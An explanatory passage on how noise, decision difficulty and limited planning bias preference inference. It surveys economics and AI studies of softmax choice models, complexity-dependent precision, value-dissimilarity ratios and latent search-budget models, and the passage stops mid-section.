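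Researchers gave Danish adults lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, each with two equally likely payoffs. In one list, the safer gamble always paid 30 or 50 kroner. The riskier gamble paid either 5 kroner or a larger amount, which rose from 60 in the first row to 220 in the last. A person who cares only about the average payoff should switch to the riskier gamble at the third row. In another list, with slightly different amounts, the same person should switch at the sixth row. The researchers measured risk aversion by counting safe choices.

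People who choose at random will make about five safe choices in either list, so errors pull the count towards five. In the 2013 working version of the study, Andersson and colleagues estimated that participants were mildly risk-averse on average. Someone with that level of risk aversion who made no errors would make 3 safe choices in the early-switch list and 6 in the late-switch list. The table compares this person with someone equally risk-averse who chooses at random 40% of the time. It also shows the correlations the researchers observed.

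| | Early-switch list | Late-switch list |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choices with no errors | 3 | 6 |
| Safe choices when 40% are random | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Correlation between test score and safe choices | −0.07 | +0.11 |

The error-prone person looks more cautious than the careful one in the early-switch list and less cautious in the late-switch list. The correlations follow this pattern, since people with higher test scores made fewer safe choices in the early-switch list and more in the late-switch list. The correlations had the same signs among the 905 people who completed both lists, so the reversal doesn't come from comparing different people.

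Each of these correlations accounts for only about 1% of the variation in safe choices. But they are hard to explain by a difference in taste, because a person who is more averse to risk should make at least as many safe choices in both lists. Random errors could produce them, but so could a rule of thumb that doesn't reflect an attitude to risk. Earlier experiments suggest that some people switch near the middle of whatever list they see, and the correlations would look the same if people with lower scores did this more often.

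Andersson and colleagues also fitted a model to both lists together. When they let only risk aversion vary with test scores, people with higher scores appeared slightly less risk averse. When they let the amount of noise vary too, higher scores were clearly associated with less noise, and the link with risk aversion was no longer statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the reversal, because the first link was only marginally significant and the fall in its size, from 0.008 to 0.004, was no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

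So estimating precision can help if the model lets it vary with whatever causes the noise, which here was differences between people. The researchers describe a balanced set of lists as only a partial solution. A follow-up study, *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020), reports that combining a balanced design with a model that lets noise vary between people reduces the bias. It again found that cognitive ability was related to noise and not to risk preferences.

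*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis by Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), argues that in most tasks random choices make people look as if they like risk. Enke and Shubatt suspect the opposite about typical experiments. The two views can differ because the direction of the bias depends on the task. *Cognitive abilities and risk-taking* also links ability to fewer errors, and finds that this can make more able people appear less averse to risk but more averse to losses.

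The question isn't fully settled. Another meta-analysis, *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, found no relationship between the two for gambles that involve losses or a mix of gains and losses. It concluded that the relationship is weaker than some studies had suggested, but did not rule one out for gains.

The answer matters for policy as well as measurement. People with lower test scores are less likely to own shares, even after researchers account for wealth and education. If they stay out of the market because they dislike risk, there is little reason to encourage them to invest. But if they stay out by mistake, simpler financial products or better information could make them better off.

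### Short-sighted planning

Distance can create false preferences in the same way that complexity does. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents moving around a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards. Each reward was worth between 0 and 4, and falling into a hole cost 10. An agent had an 80% chance of moving in its chosen direction and otherwise slid to one side.

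One of the agents planned only a few steps ahead. In the example Chan and colleagues describe, an agent that plans four steps or fewer heads for the reward at the bottom of the grid however much the one at the top is worth, because the top one is too far away for it to take into account. A softmax agent that planned all the way would take this route only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. Fitting a softmax model to the short-sighted agent's route therefore gives the estimate that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one, or better.

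Balancing the data would not fix this. Suppose the better reward is nearby half the time and far away the other half. The short-sighted agent goes to the nearby reward every time, so a fit with a term for distance would show a strong preference for nearby rewards. In the gambles example, the errors cancelled because noise moves choices towards an even split. Here the errors all go in one direction, as they do for the walker in the maze who usually settles for the blue star.

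Chan and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes more widely, including in small random environments with 64 possible sets of rewards. They simulated several kinds of biased agent and measured how much probability a program gave to the true rewards after processing an agent's actions. A program that wrongly assumed softmax could do worse than one that kept its initial probabilities whatever the agent did. This can happen because each step that would be an unlikely mistake under the true rewards lowers the probability the program gives those rewards, and the effect builds up over a long sequence of steps.

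These comparisons don't show how well the program would have done with a fitted β, because it always assumed a precision of 10. With a lower β, the program would treat each step as weaker evidence and stay closer to its initial beliefs. That would limit its errors, in line with Bajgar and colleagues' finding that underestimating precision does less harm than overestimating it. But the program still wouldn't account for the agent's failure to consider the distant reward.

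A program doesn't need a perfect model of the agent to do better than one that assumes softmax. In many cases, modeling the right kind of bias was enough, even if the strength of the bias was wrong. The program also did better than softmax even when its model swapped two forms of short-sightedness, such as planning a fixed number of steps ahead and giving too little weight to later rewards.

Errors can even help a program learn someone's preferences, if it models the errors correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, Chan and colleagues varied how far ahead a driver planned. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their preferences, so even a program with the correct model learned almost nothing about those preferences. A driver who planned three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough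 about speed. The program learned roughly half of what there was to know about this driver's preferences.

Chan and colleagues also prove that softmax choices can reveal much more than perfect ones. If a perfect chooser always picks A over B, an observer learns that A is better but not by how much. Under softmax, the error rate also shows the size of the difference. Inferring that size from the error rate is misleading when errors depend partly on how difficult the choice is.

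All of these results come from simulated agents with known rewards and simple, consistent biases. Real people may have several biases at once, and an observer can't check the inferred preferences against people's true ones.

### When the fit does no harm

If difficulty is unrelated to every feature in the model, the fit won't produce a false preference for any of those features, but it can still get wrong how much better one option is than another. Suppose precision is 1 in half of all decisions and 0.25 in the rest, with the same split at every value gap. The person picks the better option 65% of the time when the gap is 1 and 86% when it is 4. A softmax fit with one precision for all decisions would estimate that the larger gap is about three times the smaller one, when it is really four times. The ranking is correct, but an assistant that has to weigh one large benefit against several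 small ones could choose wrongly.

A fixed-precision softmax is safe if all the decisions are about equally hard. It can also give the right ranking if difficulty only adds noise and options with a given feature are better than the alternative as often as they are worse, by similar amounts. Even a biased estimate does little damage if the assistant only makes decisions where the true difference in value between the options is much larger than the false preference.

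The bias also matters less to someone who only wants to forecast choices in similar situations rather than act on the person's behalf. In the first example, the fitted model correctly predicts that the person will take 62% of the complex gambles. The forecast would fail if somebody made those gambles easier to understand, because the person should then make fewer errors, and the model attributes those errors to a dislike that a clearer description would not remove.

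Balancing the data is often hard in practice. With gambles, a researcher can use average payouts as a rough guide and include equal numbers of good and bad gambles. For most other choices, the researcher would have to know which options are better by the person's own values, which is what the researcher is trying to learn from the fit.

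## Models in which noise grows with difficulty

The smallest repair to the softmax rule keeps its formula but lets the precision differ from one decision to the next. The same person can then have a high β when choosing between two piles of cash and a low β when choosing between two sealed envelopes with sums written on them. For two options the rule becomes

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d) × gap))

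where d measures how difficult the decision is, and β(d) falls as d rises. A model of this kind has difficulty-dependent precision. If β(d) is the same for every d, it turns back into the fixed-precision softmax.

### Fitting precision and values together

An analyst first chooses features that might make a decision hard, such as the number of outcomes in a gamble. The features have to describe the decision itself. An analyst who called a decision hard because people seemed to choose badly in it would already be assuming what they want. The next step is a formula that turns the features into a precision, for example

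β = exp(c + k × d)

which keeps β positive whatever c and k are. A computer then searches for the c, the k and the option values that together make the observed choices most probable. Finally, the analyst checks whether the model predicts held-out choices better than a fixed-precision softmax does.

The person in the last section's example cared only about average payouts and had a precision of 1 for simple gambles and 0.25 for complex ones. If every gamble pays 2 more on average than the safe payment, the new model can't recover those preferences and precisions. The person takes 62% of the complex gambles, and a precision of 0.25 explains that rate exactly as well as a precision of 1 combined with a dislike of complexity worth 1.5.

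The gambles have to vary in how good they are to separate low precision from a dislike of complexity. Suppose half of the complex gambles pay 1 more than the safe payment and half pay 3 more. The person takes 56% of the first group and 68% of the second, so the log-odds are 0.25 and 0.75. Both are 0.25 times the gap in payment, as expected if precision is 0.25 and the person has no dislike of complexity. With a precision of 1, the dislike would have to be 0.75 for the first group and 2.25 for the second to produce the same rates. Fitting a single precision and a single dislike to all the complex gambles therefore gives the correct estimates, a precision of 0.25 and no dislike.

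The choice of held-out data matters for the same reason. If the analyst trains both explanations on gambles that pay 2 more than the safe payment and tests them on similar gambles, the explanations predict equally well. On complex gambles that pay 2 less than the safe payment, lower precision predicts that the person will take 38% of the gambles, while a dislike of complex gambles predicts 3%.

### Early models of shoppers and campers

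Economists who study consumers fitted models like this in the 1990s. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, assume that a person has limited mental effort to spread over many choices. Effort helps the person see the differences between options, while complexity obscures them. Since an analyst can't observe effort, they let precision depend on complexity alone.

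The model measures complexity as the entropy of the choice probabilities that a softmax with β = 1 would give. Entropy is zero if one option is certain to be chosen and highest when all the options are equally likely. Precision is then exp(θ₁ × entropy + θ₂ × entropy²). The squared term allows for the possibility that people try harder as a choice gets more complex, until they give up and take shortcuts.

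Swait and Adamowicz fitted the model to ten data sets. Four recorded real choices, including yogurt purchases and how people in São Paulo travelled to work. The other six came from surveys about hypothetical options such as flats, orange juice and moose-hunting sites. They could reject constant precision in eight of the ten, but the improvement in fit was sometimes tiny. In the largest set, which had 13,955 campsite choices, the log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) rose only from −16,491 to −16,486.

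The direction of the effect also varied. Noise rose with entropy and then fell in four of the eight sets, and only fell in the other four. In those four, people seemed most consistent in the choices that were most complex as measured by entropy. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people put more effort into these choices, or that the options were so similar in value that the noise shrank as well.

A deeper problem with entropy is that it depends only on the values of the options. The two piles of cash and the two envelopes have the same values, so they have the same entropy, and the model gives them the same error rate whatever θ₁ and θ₂ are. The model changes how errors depend on values but still leaves out difficulty in the sense used here. Swait and Adamowicz considered measuring how far apart the options are on each feature instead, but decided against it partly because features such as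 price and travel time have different units.

### Taking the difficulty from another task

Enke and Shubatt avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty in one task and using it to explain choices in another. Their complexity-augmented logit (economists call the softmax rule a logit) starts from the experiment in which people said which gamble pays more on average. For each pair of gambles, they calculated the precision that would produce the observed share of right answers. For instance, if the averages are $1.30 apart and 73% of people answer correctly, the log-odds are about 0.99 and the precision is about 0.77 per dollar. The difficulty score is one divided by the precision, or about 1.3.

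They then predicted the score from features of the gambles, as with their index of error rates. This time they left out closeness in average payout, because the gap in the softmax formula already covers it. For ordinary choices, where people pick the gamble they want, the precision is

β = a + b / predicted difficulty score

and the analyst estimates a and b along with people's tastes. If b is zero, difficulty has no effect.

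Suppose a is 0 and b is 1, and one option is worth $5 more than the other. With a score of 2, β is 0.5 and the person errs 8% of the time. With a score of 10, β is 0.1 and the person errs 38% of the time.

Enke and Shubatt fitted several models to 10,923 problems and measured how much of the variation in choice rates each one explained. A softmax over average payouts explained 46%. Adding all of prospect theory, which takes five more parameters, raised this to 58%. The average-payout model with just one more parameter, b, explained 60%. A model with both prospect theory and b explained 69%, so each accounts for some variation that the other doesn't. Adding b also removed almost all of prospect theory's misprediction of simple and complex problems.

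Counting b as a single parameter slightly understates the model's complexity, because the difficulty score relies on weights for six features. But those weights come from the average-payout task and were not fitted to the ordinary choices, so the gain is unlikely to come from overfitting.

### Dividing the value gap by a distance

In Enke and Shubatt's model, a list of features determines how hard a choice is. Moderate utility models instead use a distance between the two options:

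P(x over y) = F((value of x − value of y) / distance between x and y)

F is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. If F is logistic, the choice rule is a softmax whose precision is one divided by the distance between the options. This distance reflects how much the options' attributes differ, so it can be large even for two flats that are worth the same.

The distances must obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from x to z can't exceed the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. This makes the model testable. Suppose someone picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. A fixed-precision softmax adds the log-odds and predicts that they will pick x over z 95% of the time. A moderate utility model allows any rate above 70%. The utility gap between x and z is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the distance is at most the sum of the two smaller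 distances, so the ratio of gap to distance can't be lower than the smaller of the other two ratios. If the person picked x over z only 60% of the time, the model couldn't fit their choices with any set of distances.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, use a version of the model to settle whether options are easier or harder to compare when they are further apart. They split the difference between two options into a part v, which is proportional to the value gap, and a part h, which is a difference in make-up that leaves the value unchanged. The ratio in the formula is then

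v / √(v² + h²)

With v = 1 and h = 2, the ratio is 0.45. Doubling v raises it to 0.71, and setting h to 0 raises it to 1. A choice therefore gets easier as the options differ more in value and harder as they differ more in make-up. He and Natenzon prove that an analyst can estimate both parts from choices between pairs.

### The value-dissimilarity ratio

Shubatt and Yang use a simpler distance that also solves Swait and Adamowicz's problem with units. They convert the difference on each feature into its value to the person and add up the results, ignoring their signs. The value-dissimilarity ratio is the overall value gap divided by this sum. It is 1 if one option is at least as good on every feature, because nothing cancels out. It approaches 0 when large advantages and disadvantages almost balance.

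Shubatt and Yang illustrate the idea with phone plans. A basic plan costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte of data. One alternative costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and another costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. The table compares each alternative with the basic plan for someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month.

| | $11 plan | $32 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Total monthly cost | $50.16 | $50.16 |
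| Overall saving | $11.30 | $11.30 |
| Extra monthly fee | $0.05 | $21.05 |
| Saving on data | $11.35 | $32.35 |
| Sum of the two differences | $11.40 | $53.40 |
| Value-dissimilarity ratio | 0.99 | 0.21 |

Both alternatives save the same amount, so a fixed-precision softmax predicts the same error rate for both. But anyone can see that it is worth paying five cents more in fees to save a dollar per gigabyte, while a person has to do the multiplication to see that the $32 plan is also better.

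The ratio also rises when somebody does part of the adding up for the person. Suppose one option scores 10, 7 and 9 on three equally important features and another scores 3, 15 and 5. The first option's total is higher by 3, but the feature differences add up to 19, so the ratio is 0.16. Moving 7 points from the first option's first feature to its second changes its scores to 3, 14 and 9. Its total stays the same, but the feature differences now add up to 5, so the ratio rises to 0.6.

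Shubatt and Yang divide an option's overall advantage by the sum of its feature differences, counting drawbacks as positive amounts, while He and Natenzon divide by a measure that works like straight-line distance. The sum can give a more plausible order of difficulty. Suppose one option is 4 better than its alternative on one feature and equal on the other two, and another option is 1 worse, 2 better and 3 better than its alternative. Both have an overall advantage of 4. With equal weights, the straight-line distances are 4 and about 3.7, so He and Natenzon's model makes the option with a drawback easier to recognise as better. Shubatt and Yang's sums are 4 and 6, which give ratios of 1 and 0.67 and make the option with a drawback harder to recognise as better.

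For gambles, the sum becomes the total dissimilarity that Enke and Shubatt calculated, with payouts converted into the person's own values. For someone who cares only about average payouts, the ratio for the 80% chance of $20 and the 70% chance of $21 compared earlier is 1.30 divided by 2.70, or 0.48. Replacing the second gamble with a 21% chance of $70 lowers the ratio to 0.06. For payments over time, the features are how much each option has paid by each date. In a choice between $40 in 60 days and $60 in 61 days, the $40 option has paid more for only one day, so the ratio is about 0.99 at the discount rate that Shubatt and Yang estimated.

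Principi's 2026 theory measures a gamble's complexity by its distance from the nearest certain payment. Gambles that are complex by this measure are far from every certain payment, so under Shubatt and Yang's theory they are also hard to compare with cash. For example, two gambles that both pay $100 on average can differ in how hard they are to compare with a safe payment of $95. If the first has outcomes from $97 to $103, it beats the safe payment whatever happens, and Shubatt and Yang's ratio is 1. If the second pays $0 or $200 with equal chances, its outcomes are on average $100 away from $95, and the ratio is 0.05. But a complex gamble can still be easy to compare with another gamble if one is better in every respect.

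### Testing the ratio

Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio with 662 choices between phone plans that had two to four kinds of charge. Participants chose for an imaginary customer with known data use, so each problem had a right answer, and could earn a bonus based on how much the customer saved. By design, the plans differed in cost by one of only two amounts, so closeness in value could explain very little. This makes the experiment an unusually direct test of difficulty.

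Participants chose the more expensive plan about 5% of the time when the ratio was close to 1, and about five times as often when it was lowest. A straight line fitted to the results gives error rates of 6% and 27% for the two comparisons in the table above. Controlling for the difference in cost left the slope unchanged. Participants were also more likely to change their answer to a repeated problem when the ratio was low, with fitted rates of 26% at a ratio of 0 and 7% at a ratio of 1. Excluding participants who said they had used a calculator made little difference.

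The other tests cover 1,097 choices between delayed payments and nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. These choices have no right answer, so Shubatt and Yang counted a choice as an error if it went against the preferences that best fitted the whole group. For delayed payments, the error rate rose from about 5% at the highest ratios to 50% at the lowest. The ratio explained 60% of the variation in error rates across the delayed-payment problems and 45% across the gamble problems. Some of these "errors" must come from people who are more patient or more cautious than average, but the results were similar when Shubatt and Yang estimated preferences separately for each person. Enke and Shubatt had already used most of the gambles, so the gamble results don't independently confirm their finding.

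The next table shows how much of the variation in choice rates the ratio explains, compared with the best existing model that changes people's values instead of their noise.

| Choices | Best rival | Rival | Ratio model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | Relative thinking | 34% | 32% or 36% |
| Delayed payments | Hyperbolic discounting | 79% | 89% |
| Gambles | Prospect theory | 59% | 65% or 72% |

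In relative thinking, a given difference in price matters less when prices vary more widely. Under hyperbolic discounting, people are especially impatient about short delays. The ratio model has two figures each for phone plans and gambles because Shubatt and Yang tried simpler and more flexible versions. The model's advantage is clear for payments and gambles but not for phone plans, where it does about as well as relative thinking. Combining the two explains 42%, so the ratio captures something that relative thinking does not.

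A flexible model can fit data well even if it is wrong. To check for this, Shubatt and Yang generated artificial choices and measured how badly each model fitted them, on a scale where 0 means the model fits any choices perfectly and 1 means it does no better than a crude baseline. For gambles, the ratio model scored 0.60 and prospect theory scored 0.53, so the ratio model was less flexible, yet it explained more of the real choices. For payments and phone plans, it scored almost the same as the competing models.

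### Stakes and small differences

The ratio has no units. If every price in the phone example were ten times higher, the gap and the distance would both be ten times larger and the predicted error rate would not change. So in this theory higher stakes don't reduce errors unless they also change the trade-off.

The theory also leaves out how hard it can be to perceive a difference. If two options differ in only one respect, the ratio is 1 however small the difference is. This works for a plan that is one cent cheaper and otherwise identical, because people can read the prices, but not for Duffy and Smith's lines, which people often confused when the lengths differed by one pixel. Shubatt and Yang intend their model for cases where it is obvious which option is better on each feature and only the overall comparison is hard.

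### More than two options

With three or more options, one precision for the whole decision is not enough, because some pairs may be easy to compare and others hard. Shubatt and Yang therefore assume that a person gets a separate hint about each pair, and that the hint is more reliable when the pair's ratio is higher. The person then combines the hints and picks the option that seems best overall.

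Suppose x is better than y and y is better than z, but the person can only tell that y beats z. That comparison counts in y's favour, and they know nothing good or bad about x, so they choose y. Marketing researchers have long known that adding a clearly inferior product can increase sales of the one it resembles. A softmax can't make y the most likely choice at any β, since it always gives the best option, here x, the highest probability.

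The same reasoning applies when people state what something is worth by comparing it with a list of prices. They know the order of the prices, but if the option is hard to compare with money, their answer moves towards the middle of the list. In an experiment with 151 people, Shubatt and Yang used gambles such as a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50. Participants mostly chose the likelier, smaller prizes but put a higher money value on the less likely, larger ones. When others stated what chance of winning $24 would be equally good, they rated the likelier prizes higher. A second experiment, with delayed payments, showed the same pattern.

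A program trained on the prices would learn a preference for long shots, and one trained on the choices would learn the opposite preference. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, people can have the same preferences in both cases, because the format of the question determines which comparisons are hard.

### Learning difficulty from disagreement

All of these models need someone to say in advance what makes a decision hard. Another approach is to infer difficulty from how much people disagree. Jacob Whitehill and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, did this for images that several people had labelled. Each labeller has an ability and each image has an ease, and

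P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease))

This is a two-option softmax in which the image affects the precision and the gap between a right and a wrong label is always 1. A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when the image's ease is 1, and 62% when it is 0.25.

The program starts by guessing the correct labels, since it isn't given them. It estimates each person's ability and each image's ease from that guess, uses these estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Someone who usually agrees with able labellers gets a high ability score, and an image on which able labellers disagree gets a low ease score. The method recovered the true labels more accurately than a majority vote, even when some labellers deliberately gave wrong answers.

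Mark Beliaev and colleagues (2022) apply a related idea to sequences of actions in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Several people demonstrate a task, and each may be good at some parts and bad at others. The program learns one set of numbers describing each situation and another describing each person's skills, and combines them into the person's level of expertise in that situation, from 0 (acting at random) to 1 (following the best policy). It estimates the policy and the expertise together, so it can learn openings from one chess player and endgames from another. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess.

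That program learns what to do but doesn't infer what anyone wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) extends the approach to learning a reward. It allows for both randomness in each demonstrator's actions and a bias in the reward each demonstrator seems to pursue.

Disagreement is informative in these models because everyone is trying to give the same answer or reach the same goal. If people want different things, an image or a situation that divides them can look difficult when only their tastes differ. The approach also fails when everyone makes the same mistake. If every walker in the maze settles for the blue star because the orange one is hard to find, they all agree, and the program treats the blue star as the expert choice.

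### When noise hides a real preference

The most serious objection to difficulty-dependent precision is that it can lead to the opposite error from a fixed β. Choice rates depend only on β multiplied by the gap in value between the options, so the choice rate for a single decision can't distinguish a high β from a large gap. If β can take any positive value in each decision, each choice rate shows only which option is better, not how much better.

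Suppose a person really dislikes complex gambles, so that each is worth 1.5 less to them than it pays, and their precision is 1 for both simple and complex gambles. If every gamble pays 2 more than the safe payment, they accept simple and complex gambles at the same rates as the person whose choices were noisy. A model that lets precision fall with complexity, but has no term for disliking complexity, treats the dislike as noise. An assistant using this model would accept a complex gamble that pays 1 more than the safe payment, although to this person the gamble is worth 0.5 less than the safe payment.

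Differences between people can have the same effect. He and Natenzon show that their formula also describes groups of people who never make mistakes but have different tastes. Suppose people choose flats by rent and commute, and the weights they give the two are independent and normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If one flat is 2 units better than another on rent and 1 unit worse on commute, the average person prefers it by 1 unit, and 81% of people choose it. If the differences are 6 and 5 instead, the average person still prefers it by 1 unit, but only 60% choose it. An analyst who pooled these choices would conclude that the second comparison was harder, although everyone had picked the flat they liked better.

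Swait and Adamowicz give a similar warning about their own results, and add that differences in noise can also be mistaken for differences in taste. They cite a study in which three groups of consumers seemed to have completely different tastes, but turned out to share some of them once the researchers allowed the amount of noise to differ between groups.

Analysts can prevent this confusion only by restricting how β varies, and each restriction has a drawback. The mildest is to let β depend on a few features and let the same features affect value. Analysts can then use the data to distinguish noise from dislike, as in the example with gaps of 1 and 3, but only if the gaps vary across decisions in a way they know something about, such as a difference in average payout. If the model doesn't let these features affect value, it can't detect a dislike even when there is one.

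Enke and Shubatt's restriction is stronger because it fixes the pattern of difficulty before anyone looks at the ordinary choices, so researchers can't label a gamble as difficult just because people avoid it. It requires a second experiment whose questions have right answers, and the assumption that the same features make both tasks hard. Both requirements are reasonable for gambles, where average payout is a natural stand-in for value. It is much less clear what the equivalent task would be for choosing a flat or a career.

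Shubatt and Yang don't need a second experiment, because the weights that determine an option's value also determine the distance. They prove that, with three or more features, an analyst can recover these weights from choices between pairs, up to an overall scale. Their method relies on a strict theory of difficulty. The analyst has to list the right features, and two people with the same preferences have to find the same comparisons harder, even if one of them makes more errors overall. In this model, time pressure, poor eyesight or a forgotten option can affect the overall error rate, but not which pairs of options are hard.

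All of these models also require β to be positive, so difficulty alone can't make someone pick the worse of two options most of the time. This keeps the models from treating real preferences as errors, but it also means they can't explain the walker in the maze. Allowing negative β would account for the walker, but the same choices would then fit a preference for either star. Whitehill and colleagues can allow a labeller to have negative ability because other people's labels show what the right answer is, a check that isn't available when learning one person's preferences.

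## Models that simulate limited planning

In the hard maze, the walker usually settles for the worse star. Lower precision can't explain this, but a model that simulates the walker's search can. The model assumes that the walker looks for a good route, stops looking at some point, and heads for the best star found so far. Errors then occur when the search ends before finding the better star, and they can all go in the same direction.

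### Two stars and two search depths

Suppose star A is worth 1 and is two steps away, and star B is worth 3 and is six steps away. There is no penalty for walking. The value gap is 2, so a softmax with β = 1 assigns a 12% probability to walking to A.

Now suppose the walker never makes a random error, but is equally likely to look three or eight steps ahead. If it looks three steps ahead, it sees only A and goes there. If it looks eight steps ahead, it sees both stars and goes to B. The probability that it goes to A is therefore 50%. If the walker looked only three steps ahead on 80% of walks, that probability would be 80%, even though B is the better star.

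These models lead an observer to different conclusions from the same walk. Suppose the observer initially believes that one star is worth 3 and the other is worth 1, and that A and B are equally likely to be the better star. If A is better, softmax gives a walk to A a probability of 88%, while the limited planner always goes to A because both searches find it. The table shows the probability the observer should assign to the walker preferring A after seeing the walk.

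| What the observer sees | Assuming softmax | Assuming limited planning |
|---|---|---|
| One walk to A | 88% | 67% |
| Three walks to A | 99.8% | 89% |
| One walk to B | 12% | 0% |

A walk to A is much weaker evidence of a preference for A under limited planning, because the walker may not have found B. But a walk to B shows that the walker prefers B, since they must have looked far enough to see both stars and chosen the more distant one.

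The second row assumes that the walker looks a new distance ahead on each walk. If some people always look three steps ahead and others always look eight, the figure stays at 67% however many times one person walks to A. If the observer knows that someone never looks beyond three steps, that person's walks to A give no information about how much they would like B. So a model of limited planning may show that the true preference can't be inferred from the data, rather than correct a false one.

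### The budget as a hidden variable

In practice, an observer does not know how much the walker values the stars or how far ahead the walker looks. The latent inference budget model of Jacob and colleagues estimates both. The budget here is how far ahead the walker looks, and it is "latent" because nobody observes it directly.

The model assumes that a person repeats the same process at every step:

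1. They draw a budget from their own distribution of budgets. One person might usually look two steps ahead and occasionally five.
2. They search until the budget runs out.
3. They choose an action using whatever the search has found.

An analyst who sees only the action has to allow for every budget that could have produced it. The probability of the action is

P(action) = sum over budgets k of P(budget k) × P(action after a search of length k)

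For the two stars, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 50%. A computer then adjusts the rewards and the budget probabilities to make all the recorded actions as probable as possible. People in a group can have the same rewards but different budgets. For example, chess players all want to win, but some calculate further than others.

Jacob and colleagues compute the sum without running a separate search for every budget. They use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and still return an answer. A search that looks eight steps ahead has already looked three steps ahead, so the program can record what the walker would have done if the search had stopped there, then continue. Covering every depth from 1 to 20 takes 20 layers of steps in a single search, compared with 210 if the search restarts for each depth.

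Jacob and colleagues point out that an estimated budget could help an assistant decide what to do. If the walker in the maze heads for the blue star because the orange one is hard to find, a hint such as "move right" at the start would be enough. An assistant that had inferred a preference for blue would have no reason to give the hint.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a rough estimate that ignored walls to value the squares they could reach. They then chose a direction by softmax over the search results, so their choices still contained some random noise.

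The latent budget model predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a softmax based on the true value of each route. Models that assumed the same search depth for every agent predicted 5% and 16%. The softmax is a weak baseline, because guessing at random among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. The latent budget model also had an unusual advantage, because it assumed exactly the search process that the agents used.

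The model recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, whereas the softmax model's fitted precision did not differ between agents who looked 1 step ahead and agents who looked 20. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the model's remaining errors come from its estimates of what the exits are worth. Some of those errors must come from the agents' own random choices, which no model could predict. But if the suggestion is even partly right, the model estimated the limits on the agents' planning more accurately than their preferences.

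The colour game tests this with people. A speaker describes one of three patches to a partner, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker who does none describes a purple patch as "purple". A speaker who does one round notices that another patch is also purple and might say "blue", because a partner who takes words literally will then pick the right patch.

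With pairs of players grouped by skill, the latent budget model identified the speaker's patch 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a softmax version. With rounds grouped by difficulty, it scored 82.7% and softmax scored 83.5%. A model with no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3%. Jacob and colleagues explain that even this model has all three colours as input, which leaves little room for improvement.

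The estimated budgets are more informative than these scores. The weakest pairs seemed to use only literal descriptions, while stronger pairs sometimes took the partner's view into account. Speakers did so only in the hardest rounds, so people seem to reason more when the colours are harder to tell apart. A model that assumes people reason less in difficult decisions would predict the opposite. A difficult decision can still require more reasoning than a person's budget allows, even when they have increased it.

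For chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The model predicted 44.17% of moves when it estimated a separate budget for each level of player rating. Its competitor, which predicted 43.77%, was another search model rather than a softmax over true values. It fixed the amount of search and varied how much players relied on the results instead of on their first impression of each move. Even a program that imitated human moves without any search predicted 42.06%, so the estimated budgets added little. But they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if they measure how much players calculate.

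The chess test also provides little evidence about learning preferences, because Jacob and colleagues had already used about 6 million human moves to train the program's estimates of how good each position is, and they kept those estimates fixed while they estimated the budgets.

### Planning in stages

People often plan part of a route, follow it, and then plan the next part. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues use this habit to infer a person's goal while the person is still pursuing it.

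Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model gives a simulated planner a random budget of situations it can examine before it has to act. With the settings in most of their tests, the budget averages about 38. The planner searches with a version of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. For each situation, A* adds the distance to reach it to a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and it examines the situations with the lowest totals first. The model makes this order partly random, using a softmax over the totals. When the budget runs out, the planner goes to the last situation it examined and plans again from there.

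The softmax therefore affects what the planner thinks about, but not how it carries out a plan, so a single mistake can last for many steps. A planner who has overlooked a locked door will walk all the way to it, whereas an ordinary softmax would treat each of those steps as a separate random error.

To infer a goal, the program keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed step, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the step and extends only the plans that have run out. It also drops unlikely guesses and occasionally brings back discarded goals, in case later steps make them plausible.

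One test is a game in which an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one example, the agent uses its first key to get closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needs to collect two other keys to reach the gem. The program still infers that the agent wants the blue gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed ten such paths to eight people and asked them what the agent's goal was. Six of the paths included a detour or a failure. The program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human answers, compared with 0.51 for a softmax model. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed, and people quickly changed their minds about its goal. The softmax model kept favouring the old goal, because it treats backtracking as a fairly likely accident.

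These figures measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used simulated agents in four tasks to check how often each program ranked the true goal first. The table shows the results a quarter and three quarters of the way along the agents' paths. The softmax program had an advantage because it started with information about which situations would come up on the paths and could concentrate its calculations on them.

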